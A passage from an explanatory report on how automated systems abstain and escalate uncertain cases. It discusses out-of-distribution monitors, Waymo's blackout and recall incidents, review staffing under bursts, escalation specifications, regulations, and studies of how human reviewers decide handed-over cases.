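Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since together they stop about half of the errors. But together they also reject about 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would stop 41% of the errors. The error rate on the remaining images (the selective risk) falls only slightly, from 20.2% to 17.7%. The out-of-distribution monitor on its own did hardly better than chance, with a safety gain of 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for rejecting the same number of images at random. Safety gain therefore means little without the number of rejections. The out-of-model-scope monitor achieved most of the improvement in selective risk with about a quarter of the rejections.

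The results changed when the researchers degraded the images. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-model-scope monitor stopped few of these errors, with a safety gain of 4.7%, while the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image and left no hazard. In medium fog, the model was still right on 73.9% of images, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 78.6% of the images, most of which the model had answered correctly. It also missed most of the errors under medium frosted blur, where its safety gain was 6.0% and the remaining hazard was 32.7%.

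Dario and colleagues describe rejecting abnormal images on which the model does well as a precautionary principle, and consider it acceptable because such images are rare in practice. This is close to the reply about luck, which applies to one of the two conditions better than the other. Under the strongest noise, correct answers are exceptions, so rejecting them loses little. In medium fog the model is right about three times in four, which is not luck, although it may still be too low for landing an aircraft. The harm from rejection also depends on how often fog occurs at a particular airport. The researchers conclude that their monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

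A monitor can also learn from the model's record of errors. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, group driving images by conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and contrast, and learn readable rules for which groups the vision system handles reliably. They report each group's error rate with an allowance for sample size. On their driving data, this monitor improved safety more than other recent monitors did while maintaining availability. An engineer can also read its rules to see which conditions lead to abstention and check whether they make sense.

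### Tests that leave out the cases for abstaining

All of these measures require a test set that includes inputs on which the system should abstain. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a working system that had no such test set. The system collects documents about a case and decides which reasons from a fixed list explain the outcome. A language model reads each document separately and either names a reason or reports insufficient evidence. The system then adds up the votes for each reason, giving more weight to longer documents where the model cites its grounds. If no reason's total reaches a fixed threshold, the system abstains.

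Wu's own analysis casts doubt on that fixed total. Suppose the model names a reason in 90% of documents when the reason is correct and in 20% when it is not, and the reason is correct in one case in five. If two of three documents name it, the probability that it is correct is about 39%. If two of six name it, the probability is about 0.1%, because four documents don't name it instead of one. The vote total is the same in both cases, so a fixed threshold makes the system answer too often when there are many documents. The same problem can affect any system that adds up alarms from a varying number of detectors.

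Wu's evaluation did not show how often this led to answers without good support. Of 1,000 labelled cases, 162 passed the study's filter, and Wu used 33 of them for evaluation. The filter had removed every case that people had labelled "not determinable", where abstaining is the right response. The system's answers were right 77% of the time, compared with 65% when the language model read all the documents at once, but neither figure shows what would have happened on a case with no right answer. Wu acknowledges this, makes no claim about the value of abstention and publishes no risk–coverage curve.

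Image tests can easily have the same gap. To measure abstention, an operator has to keep images like the 980 undecided ones that Rozumnyi and colleagues left out. Wu recommends rerunning the evaluation on the unfiltered cases and counting an abstention as correct wherever the label is "not determinable".

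## What the system does after a flag

Wu recommends counting an abstention as correct when a case has no right answer. This rewards the system for withholding its label, but abstaining still has consequences because the case needs an outcome. A patient whose scan gets no automatic reading has to wait for another reading, and a driverless car that does not cross a junction is still in the road. The abstention rule treated the cost of a review, A, as fixed, but in practice A depends on what the system does in the meantime and on how many other cases are waiting.

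### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before going. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

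Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some blocking intersections. Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday evening.

Waymo does not say what triggers a confirmation request, and it may not be an out-of-distribution detector. But as after a detector's flag, the system holds back, does something provisional and asks for a decision. Waymo writes that the arrangement dated from its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and had worked in smaller outages. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but when a single cause makes many cars wait in the same streets, each one worsens traffic for the others, and the queue for answers lengthens the waits.

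Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer requests would shorten the queue but would also remove checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often the answers changed what the cars did. Waymo's account gives no figures for this, the number of requests or the length of the delays. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society urges the company to be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents.

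### Six fallbacks

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of robot safety, states that no response is safe everywhere. Each common fallback has cases that suit it and cases where it does harm:

| Fallback | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot arm on a fixed base loses track of an object | A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright |
| Slow down | A car nears an unclear object on an empty street | The road ahead is flooded and the car keeps going |
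| Hold the last safe state | A van hides the officer who told a car to wait | A car holds its speed as workers close its lane |
| Use a simpler rule | A car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop | An officer is directing traffic at that signal |
| Ask for more data | A food app asks for a second photograph | A stroke patient waits while staff repeat a scan |
| Hand over | A specialist has an hour to study an image | A remote team has a backlog and the car is blocking a junction |

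Driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025). *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is carrying a person or gripping something hot or fragile. It suggests retreating slowly, setting the object down, pressing less hard or finding a stable support, depending on how much control remains.

Slowing down gives the system more time, but this helps only if the system then takes further action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, concerns Waymo cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car met an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. When a car recognises the flooding but doesn't stop, the fault is in its response, so a better detector would not help.

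The time available rules out some fallbacks. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a system has to detect a hazard and respond before it becomes impossible to recover. If a person makes the decision, this means

detection time + waiting time + decision time + time to act < time until harm

A car at 40 mph covers about 180 metres in ten seconds. If the flood is 100 metres ahead, a remote answer that takes ten seconds comes too late, so the car has to brake before asking for help. Handing over therefore always needs a second fallback for the period before the answer arrives. Asking for more data, which for a robot can mean moving its camera or touching the object, also needs a fallback for the wait.

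### Holding a state, and giving up a road

In November 2026 Waymo issued two safety recalls, which for its cars mean changes to the software or to where they may drive. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one followed a collision at an intersection, where a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

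If a police officer tells a self-driving car to wait and a passing van then blocks the car's view of the officer, the instruction still applies. A car that acts only on the current camera image would lose the instruction, so it needs to store the last one it received. The stored instruction also needs an end, because the officer may leave without signalling and the car would then wait forever. A workable rule might keep the car stopped until the officer waves it on, and have it request help if no signal comes within a set time. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises a harder case, in which the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer.

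Ending a hold too early caused an earlier recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that correctly stopped for school buses but set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo updated the software, but according to Claims Journal, most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after the update. In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed.

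The other November recall concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Rivers reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury. In July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) had already described cars driving into freeway construction zones, some because they did not recognise the zone and others because they wrongly prioritised a different hazard. Better detection can correct only the failure to recognise the zone.

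In another incident Hogan describes, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California.

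Staying off freeways is also abstention, applied to a whole class of roads instead of a single moment. It works even if the cars cannot recognise a closed lane, because it needs only a map. But it also rules out every freeway trip that the cars would have completed safely. Rivers reports that staying off freeways is the current remedy for all 4,488 cars in the recall while Waymo works on a permanent one. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems.

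### When most of the components have abstained

Many systems combine several models, and some of these may return nothing while the others still work. *Fusion Under Component Failure* describes such failures in a deployed detector of AI-generated images. Three models produce five scores, and another model combines the scores into one probability that the image is synthetic. If a component fails, the system marks its score as missing. If all five scores are missing, the system gives no verdict.

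None of the components abstained on any of the 2,080 ordinary test images, so the researchers built 14 awkward files to provoke failures. On a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing. The remaining score gave a 1.9% probability that the image was synthetic, yet the system reported 99.85%. On a strip 4,096 pixels wide and three high, three scores were missing and the other two were 28% and 22%, yet the system reported 99.91%. The system marked both verdicts as degraded, but a user who read only the number would have been misled.

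The combining model is a set of decision trees. When a score is missing, each tree sends the image down a default branch. The developers had never trained the model on missing scores, so the defaults were arbitrary, and nearly all of them led towards "synthetic". With every score missing, the model itself gives 99.95% for "synthetic". An earlier version of the system recorded a failure as 0, which means "certainly real", so failures pushed the result towards "real" instead.

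A simple rule outside the model prevents both mistakes. If scores remain from at least two different kinds of model, the system averages them. Otherwise, the whole system abstains. Under this rule, the single-pixel image gets no verdict and the strip gets 25%. Counting kinds of model is safer than counting scores, because three of the five scores come from models that share a preprocessing step and failed together both times.

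Training the combining model with missing scores also helps. When the researchers deleted half of all scores at random, a model trained on complete data fell from 98% accuracy to 73%, while models trained with missing scores stayed at about 91%. Random deletion is an easier test than real failures, which come in groups. The real failures were also processing faults rather than responses to unfamiliar content, and two files are a small sample. Even so, if the invented classifier's detector crashes and returns no score, the system should treat the image as flagged.

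### Review capacity and bursts

The invented detector raises 565 flags on an average day, which take about 47 hours to review at five minutes each. Suppose the images arrive during a seven-hour working day. One reviewer can decide 84 cases in that time, so seven reviewers can decide 588, which looks like enough.

It is only just enough, and cases do not arrive at even intervals. Erlang's formula for queues, which assumes random arrivals and review times that vary widely around the average, gives these long-run figures:

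| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96% | 16 minutes |
| 8 | 84% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 17 seconds |

Adding an eighth reviewer cuts the average wait by almost 90%. A manager who sees staff idle for a sixth of the day may want to remove that reviewer, but the idle time keeps the queue short.

Now suppose unfamiliar cases rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, which raises flags to 1,150. Reviewing those flags would take about 96 hours and require 14 reviewers. Seven reviewers would end the day with 562 cases undecided, and the last image to arrive would wait nearly a full working day. If the burst lasted five days, the backlog would reach 2,810. Seven reviewers can clear only 23 cases a day beyond the normal load, so they would need about 122 working days to catch up. With ten reviewers, the backlog after the same burst would be 1,550 and would take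 six days to clear.

Chance alone would almost never produce such a day, since the number of flags normally stays between 520 and 610. Unfamiliar cases arrive in bursts because they often share a cause. A power cut darkens every signal in a district, a software update changes the pictures from every camera of one model, and an outbreak sends the same new disease to many clinics. Staffing for the average of quiet months will therefore leave too few people to handle the flags during a burst, when the detector matters most.

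A priority rule changes which cases wait, but not how many. Suppose 200 of the 1,150 flagged cases are urgent. If the seven reviewers take cases in random order, they will decide about 102 of the urgent ones that day. If they take urgent cases first, they will decide all 200. The operator can rank cases by the expected harm of answering them, as in the earlier formula, adjusted for how quickly the harm of waiting grows. Low-priority cases also need a limit on how long they can wait, or they may never be reviewed.

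Reserve staff add capacity if they arrive in time. Seven extra reviewers raise the daily limit to 1,176 cases, which is enough for the burst. If they start three hours into the first day, 226 cases are still undecided that evening, compared with 562 without them. They need to be trained beforehand because nobody is free to teach them during a burst.

The safe default is what the system does with flagged cases that no person gets to. It has to be safe even when hundreds of cases trigger it at once, which is harder than being safe for one. In San Francisco, vehicles that stopped in the road did not meet this requirement, and parking out of the way came closer to meeting it.

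The shared cause can also make the work easier. Suppose that 900 extra unfamiliar images all come from one model of camera. A reviewer who notices this can inspect a few dozen and ask the operator to hold everything from those cameras. The hold also catches the 270 or so images that the detector accepted, which reviewing the queue would not find. This matters because misses rise tenfold, from 30 a day to 300, while flags only double.

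### Writing the specification

An escalation specification states what happens after a flag, so that nobody has to improvise during a burst of flags. It needs eight fields.

Detector failures should trigger the response, as high scores do, and an unusual number of flags should set off a separate alarm. The immediate action has to work without human help. How long a case can safely wait determines the time allowed for handling it, and staffing has to fit that limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends putting an expiry time on commands and permissions too, since an approval given for one situation may be wrong a moment later.

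The policy needs to state what reviewers have the authority to do, as well as who they are. According to the survey, human intervention protects little when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. For example, a reviewer who can see that a camera is faulty but cannot suspend it will go on reviewing its images one by one. The policy also needs to state what reviewers see, including whether they see the classifier's withheld label, which can sway their judgement.

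Designers can easily leave the field for unanswered cases blank, and the software will then follow whatever default its programmers wrote. The worst default would release the withheld label when time runs out, so the flag would delay a doubtful answer without improving it.

The school-bus recall suggests that resuming normal service also needs a test. Suppose the operator has suspended automatic labels for a group of images and wants to restore them. Two people check 300 images that the detector would have accepted. In normal conditions, about 0.3% of accepted images are unfamiliar, so they should find about one. During the burst, the share is 3.4%, so they should find about ten. If the operator resumes service when they find three or fewer, the test will pass about 98% of the time in normal conditions and about 1% of the time in burst conditions. Requiring them to find no unfamiliar images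 would be a mistake, because the test would then fail about six times in ten in normal conditions.

For the invented classifier, suppose that each of the 20 labels sends an image to a different team. The specification could read:

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The score passes the threshold, or the detector returns no valid score. More than 110 flags in an hour set off a burst alarm. |
| Immediate action | The system withholds the label, keeps the image from all 20 teams and tells the sender that a person will look at it. |
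| Time allowed | Two working hours for urgent images and one working day for the rest. |
| Who may decide | Any trained reviewer may choose a listed label or "none of these". The duty manager may call in reserves or suspend automatic labels for a source. Only the validation team may move the threshold. |
| What they see | The image, its source, the reason for the flag, the time left and examples of each class, but not the withheld label. |
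| If nobody answers | An urgent image goes to the duty manager by telephone. Any other goes to a general team as "unclassified". The system never releases the withheld label. |
| How service resumes | A single case moves on when a reviewer decides it. A suspended source returns when two people find at most three unfamiliar images among 300 that the detector would have accepted. |
| What the system records | The image, score, threshold and software version; the times of the flag and the answer; the decision and who made it; and every use of the default. |

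On an average day the detector raises about 81 flags an hour, so random variation will rarely set off the burst alarm. During the burst it raises about 164 an hour, and the alarm sounds within the first hour. The operator can use the records to check the assumptions behind the arrangement, such as the five minutes per case, and to count how often reviewers disagreed with the withheld label. Waymo's account of the power cut doesn't include figures like these.

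### What laws and standards require

Standards for automated vehicles contain several of these fields. SAE J3016, the industry's classification of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals them to, while a level 4 system must reach the minimal risk condition without help.

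UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, specifies what happens if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure requires it earlier. Under the original version of the regulation, the car slows down inside its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres during the ten seconds and at least another 160 while braking. The system therefore has to keep driving safely for about half a kilometre after the request, and the car then stops in a traffic lane, which can be dangerous.

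The European Union's AI Act is broader and less exact. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can disregard or reverse an output and can stop the system "in a safe state". Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 15 lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. These duties take effect in stages, and most requirements for vehicles are left to separate law. The Act sets no response time or number of reviewers, so an operator could have a stop button and qualified staff but still get more flagged cases than the staff can review.

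California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on April 28. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send a company an electronic request to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Sierra Daily News adds that cars already in the area must leave and no others may enter, and that the rules set new standards for remote operations staff. These requests let an official trigger the fallback even when the cars have not detected the emergency.

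EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas faced a similar problem when robotaxis blocked first responders. The state adopted rules that require licences and emergency response plans and strengthen oversight of the fleets. An emergency response plan is useful only if it still works when many cars need help at once. California's 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, so it doesn't cover the requests from cars that piled up during the San Francisco power cut.

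## How people decide cases the system hands over

The operator's specification sends each flagged image to a reviewer and hides the classifier's label. The earlier calculations of what abstention achieves assumed that this reviewer always decides correctly. In the invented example, the classifier makes 496 errors a day without abstention and 331 on the cases it still decides with it, but the reviewers' errors on the 565 flagged cases count as well:

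total errors = 331 + 565 × reviewers' error rate

If reviewers get 10% of flagged cases wrong, the total is about 388 errors. If they get 29% wrong, the total is back to 496, and the operator is paying for 47 hours of review a day without reducing errors. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents in companies, counts human review as part of the system because the abstention rate doesn't show what happens to the cases handed over.

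Researchers usually estimate the combined result of a person and a model by simulation. They collect the person's and the model's decisions separately on the same cases, then use the person's decision wherever the model would have abstained. This assumes that people who are told the model has deferred to them decide as they would without a model.

### A test with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, and each cause has its own treatment, so every case requires three decisions.

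Each clinician decided three cases before hearing about any AI. The researchers then introduced a model that scores the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100, and randomly split the clinicians into two groups for six more cases. One group of 125 saw all the scores. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of scores likely to mislead them. Before continuing, this second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model might or might not have rated the condition as likely.

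The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld the wrong ones and deliberately added a few correct ones, about 11% of the total, because a real abstention rule would also make mistakes. These are the results for the decisions on which the model could defer:

| | No AI | Scores shown, mostly wrong | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
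| Missed treatments, as a share of those needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% illustrates automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that deferral made clinicians less accurate overall, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

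They offer two explanations but tested neither. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the model had found no disease, despite the check on their understanding. Or seeing scores for some conditions may have made those conditions come to mind more easily than the ones without a score.

Experience with such tools may help. Among clinicians who had used one before, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, while among the others they rose from 30% to 43%. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so some of the rise in missed treatments could reflect the order of the cases. Clinicians may also decide differently about a live patient than about a written case.

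### The wording of the handover

An earlier experiment had a more favourable result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Each participant judged 80 images on which a model had abstained, 20 with each of four messages. (The last two figures follow from the published averages.)

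| Message with the image | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues chose the images so that the model was right on half of them. The deferral notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points, perhaps because participants inferred that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. The researchers did not measure how long people looked, so this explanation is a guess.

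Showing the prediction without the notice raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had labelled correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had labelled wrongly. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so there was little room for a correct prediction to help. Without seeing the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model had labelled correctly and on 50.5%, about chance, of those it had labelled wrongly. Reviewers may therefore be least accurate on the cases where the classifier most needs correcting.

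The benefit of the notice may not carry over to cases that require several decisions at once. In the wildlife task, participants who saw only the notice had one yes-or-no question and no other output. A clinician may see a deferral for pneumonia beside a high score for heart failure. That score already seems to explain the patient's shortness of breath, and concentrating harder doesn't remove the explanation.

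The two studies also have different baselines. Even the wildlife participants who saw no message knew they were working with an AI model and had practised with it, so the experiment compares messages and does not show how people decide without a model. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. The invented classifier is closer to the wildlife task because it gives each image one label, while a system that reports several findings on one scan is closer to the clinical study.

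### What the mix of cases does to judgement

An abstention rule also determines which kinds of case reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that such rules hand over rare classes far more often than common ones. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. Three different rules each handed over about 10% of all cases, but between 38% and 48% of that class.

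Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, 62% when nine in ten were, and 79% when one in ten was. People were also worse at recognising non-smooth galaxies when those were more common. The difference in overall accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant.

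This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, known from baggage screening and mammography, in which people miss targets because they are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that a long run of identical answers made participants doubt themselves. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. The researchers do not consider this evidence conclusive, but they propose telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

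Reviewers for the invented classifier could make either mistake. Seven in eight flagged images show a listed class, so a reviewer who expects flagged images to be strange may choose "none of these" too often. Only about three in 1,000 images in the random review of accepted images are unfamiliar, so reviewers may stop noticing them.

The lack of a flag can also mislead reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with ten breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high number of AI errors. Even so, the operator has reason to measure how well people check accepted images, which it can do by secretly adding images already known to be unfamiliar. If reviewers catch 60% of the added images and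 find three other unfamiliar images among 1,000 the system accepted, this suggests that the 1,000 contained about five.

### False alarms, workload and lost practice

Intensive-care nurses have long dealt with alarms that are mostly unnecessary. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day, and studies in which more than 80% of alarms required no intervention. Staff who get used to such alarms respond more slowly and less often, which is called alarm fatigue. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites several studies in which over 60% of alarms got no timely response.

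In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 staff in São Paulo, 85% of nurses and 70% of nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These results are self-reports, so they do not show how much performance would improve with fewer false alarms.

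A bedside alarm also interrupts other work, while a flagged image waits for someone whose job is to decide it, so fatigue among image reviewers may show up as hurried answers. If the detector flagged 70 of the day's 100 unfamiliar images and hurried reviewers gave a listed label to 30% of those, 21 flagged images would be mislabeled. Adding the 30 that the detector missed would bring the total to 51 wrong labels.

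Reviewers also have trouble noticing when a detector is failing. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. About 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see its overall error rates.

Abstention can reduce the work of weighing advice and affect how people respond when the system does answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions among the first six. Everyone received advice on the last two. Self-rated experts accepted that advice 53% of the time if the adviser had abstained earlier and 38%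 if it had not. The other participants accepted it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' greater acceptance of advice to a lighter mental burden. All the advice in the experiment was sound, but accepting more of it did not always improve decisions. Each decision had two equally good options, and on the last two decisions the adviser told anyone who had already chosen a good option to switch to the other. If some of the advice were wrong, the same effect could increase automation bias.

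People may also lose skills that they no longer practise, although the evidence conflicts. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

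Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI use, across 5,013 procedures. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors showed no lasting change either, once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients. With so few doctors, a moderate loss of skill is still possible, and the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%.

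These doctors still performed whole procedures, whereas a reviewer who receives only flagged cases stops seeing ordinary ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, found that studies rarely mentioned loss of skill and had not evaluated it systematically over time. The random review of accepted images is an easy precaution because it gives every reviewer some ordinary cases to decide.

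### What the message should show

The wildlife experiment supports having the operator's specification require that reviewers be told the system has abstained and that its label be hidden. People were less accurate when they saw the label with the deferral notice than when they saw the notice alone. The clinical study shows that the message also has to keep people from reading an abstention as a "no". Explaining this beforehand may not be enough, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had passed a check on this point.

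Requiring an answer to every question may not be enough either. Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians rate the likelihood of all three conditions before choosing treatments, but the clinicians still missed more of the treatments patients needed. If a system withholds only some of its outputs, designers could hide the rest until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends such an independent first assessment when training clinicians. Its effect on missed treatments after a deferral is untested.

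Some products have to show the model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case's advice, based on ratings from three language models. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which helped.

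For the invented classifier, the message could read:

> The system has not labelled this image because its detector score was above the threshold. The flag is not evidence for or against any class. In normal conditions, about seven in eight flagged images show one of the 20 classes. Many images in a row may have the same answer. Please use the image and its source to choose a class or "none of these". Time left: 1 hour 40 minutes.

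The proportion in the message needs updating when conditions change. During the burst described earlier, with 1,000 unfamiliar images a day, about 61% of flagged images would show something outside the 20 classes. Reviewers who still saw a message that seven in eight flagged images were familiar would lean towards the wrong answer.

### Testing people and system together

A large study of British breast screening shows how much testing the model alone can leave out. Two people normally read each mammogram, and a further reading, called arbitration, settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system for about 45,600 past screenings and had 22 readers arbitrate where needed.

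The first reader or the AI flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screenings. Arbitration reduced this to 8.8%. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, including 28 for interval cancers. They sometimes had good reason, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was recorded. They also removed most of the false alarms.

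The final results were about as accurate as with two human readers. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading took 40% less time, although arbitrations rose by 53%. But most of the earlier detection that the AI seemed to offer was lost.

The operator of the invented classifier could test its planned message by randomly assigning reviewers to see flagged images either with the message or with no mention of a classifier. Both groups should judge the same images in random order. The operator should count unfamiliar images given a listed label separately from familiar images called "none of these", because the two groups could make a similar number of errors in total but of different kinds. If reviewers see the model's output at some stage, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording their first decision, the output and their final decision, then counting both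 corrections and changes from right to wrong.

The test also needs a realistic mix of cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread a test set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In ordinary screening, readers had caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the test, without AI, they caught 81% and cleared 67%. With AI, they caught 75% and cleared 86%. A test filled with unfamiliar images could likewise make reviewers look far more alert than they would be at work.

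A test with a realistic mix of familiar and unfamiliar images has to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in misses seen in the clinical study, from 31% to 42%, each group needs about 300 decisions on unfamiliar images. If one flagged image in eight is unfamiliar, that means about 2,400 flagged images per group, or just over four days of flags. The number needed is higher in practice because answers from the same reviewer tend to be similar.

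If reviewers also take the images, the test should include that step. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan.

Before anyone acts on the flags, the system can run silently on live inputs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports such a run at 12 sites, with 9,266 cases and no effect on care. The run showed that the inputs had shifted and the threshold needed resetting. A silent run cannot show how people respond to flags, so the operator still needs to repeat the reviewer test, using the new threshold and the workload of a burst, because reviewers who decide 565 images a day accurately may do much worse when 1,150 are waiting.

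## Abstention in language models and agents

The invented classifier has 20 classes and a known set of training images, so its operator can say which inputs are unfamiliar. A large language model has no comparable list of familiar inputs. It learns to continue text, much of it from the public internet, and then answers questions on almost any subject. Developers can also make it an agent by giving it tools such as a browser or a command line. The operator still has to decide when the model should abstain, but needs another way to identify those cases.

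### What replaces unfamiliarity

Language models are trained on much of the internet, so few questions are clearly out of distribution. People outside the developer usually cannot inspect the training text, so they cannot measure how far an input is from it or check whether test questions appeared in it. Training also runs in stages, from general text to example answers to reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. An input can be common in one stage and absent from the next. The clearest boundary is the date when developers collected the data, since it cannot include later events.

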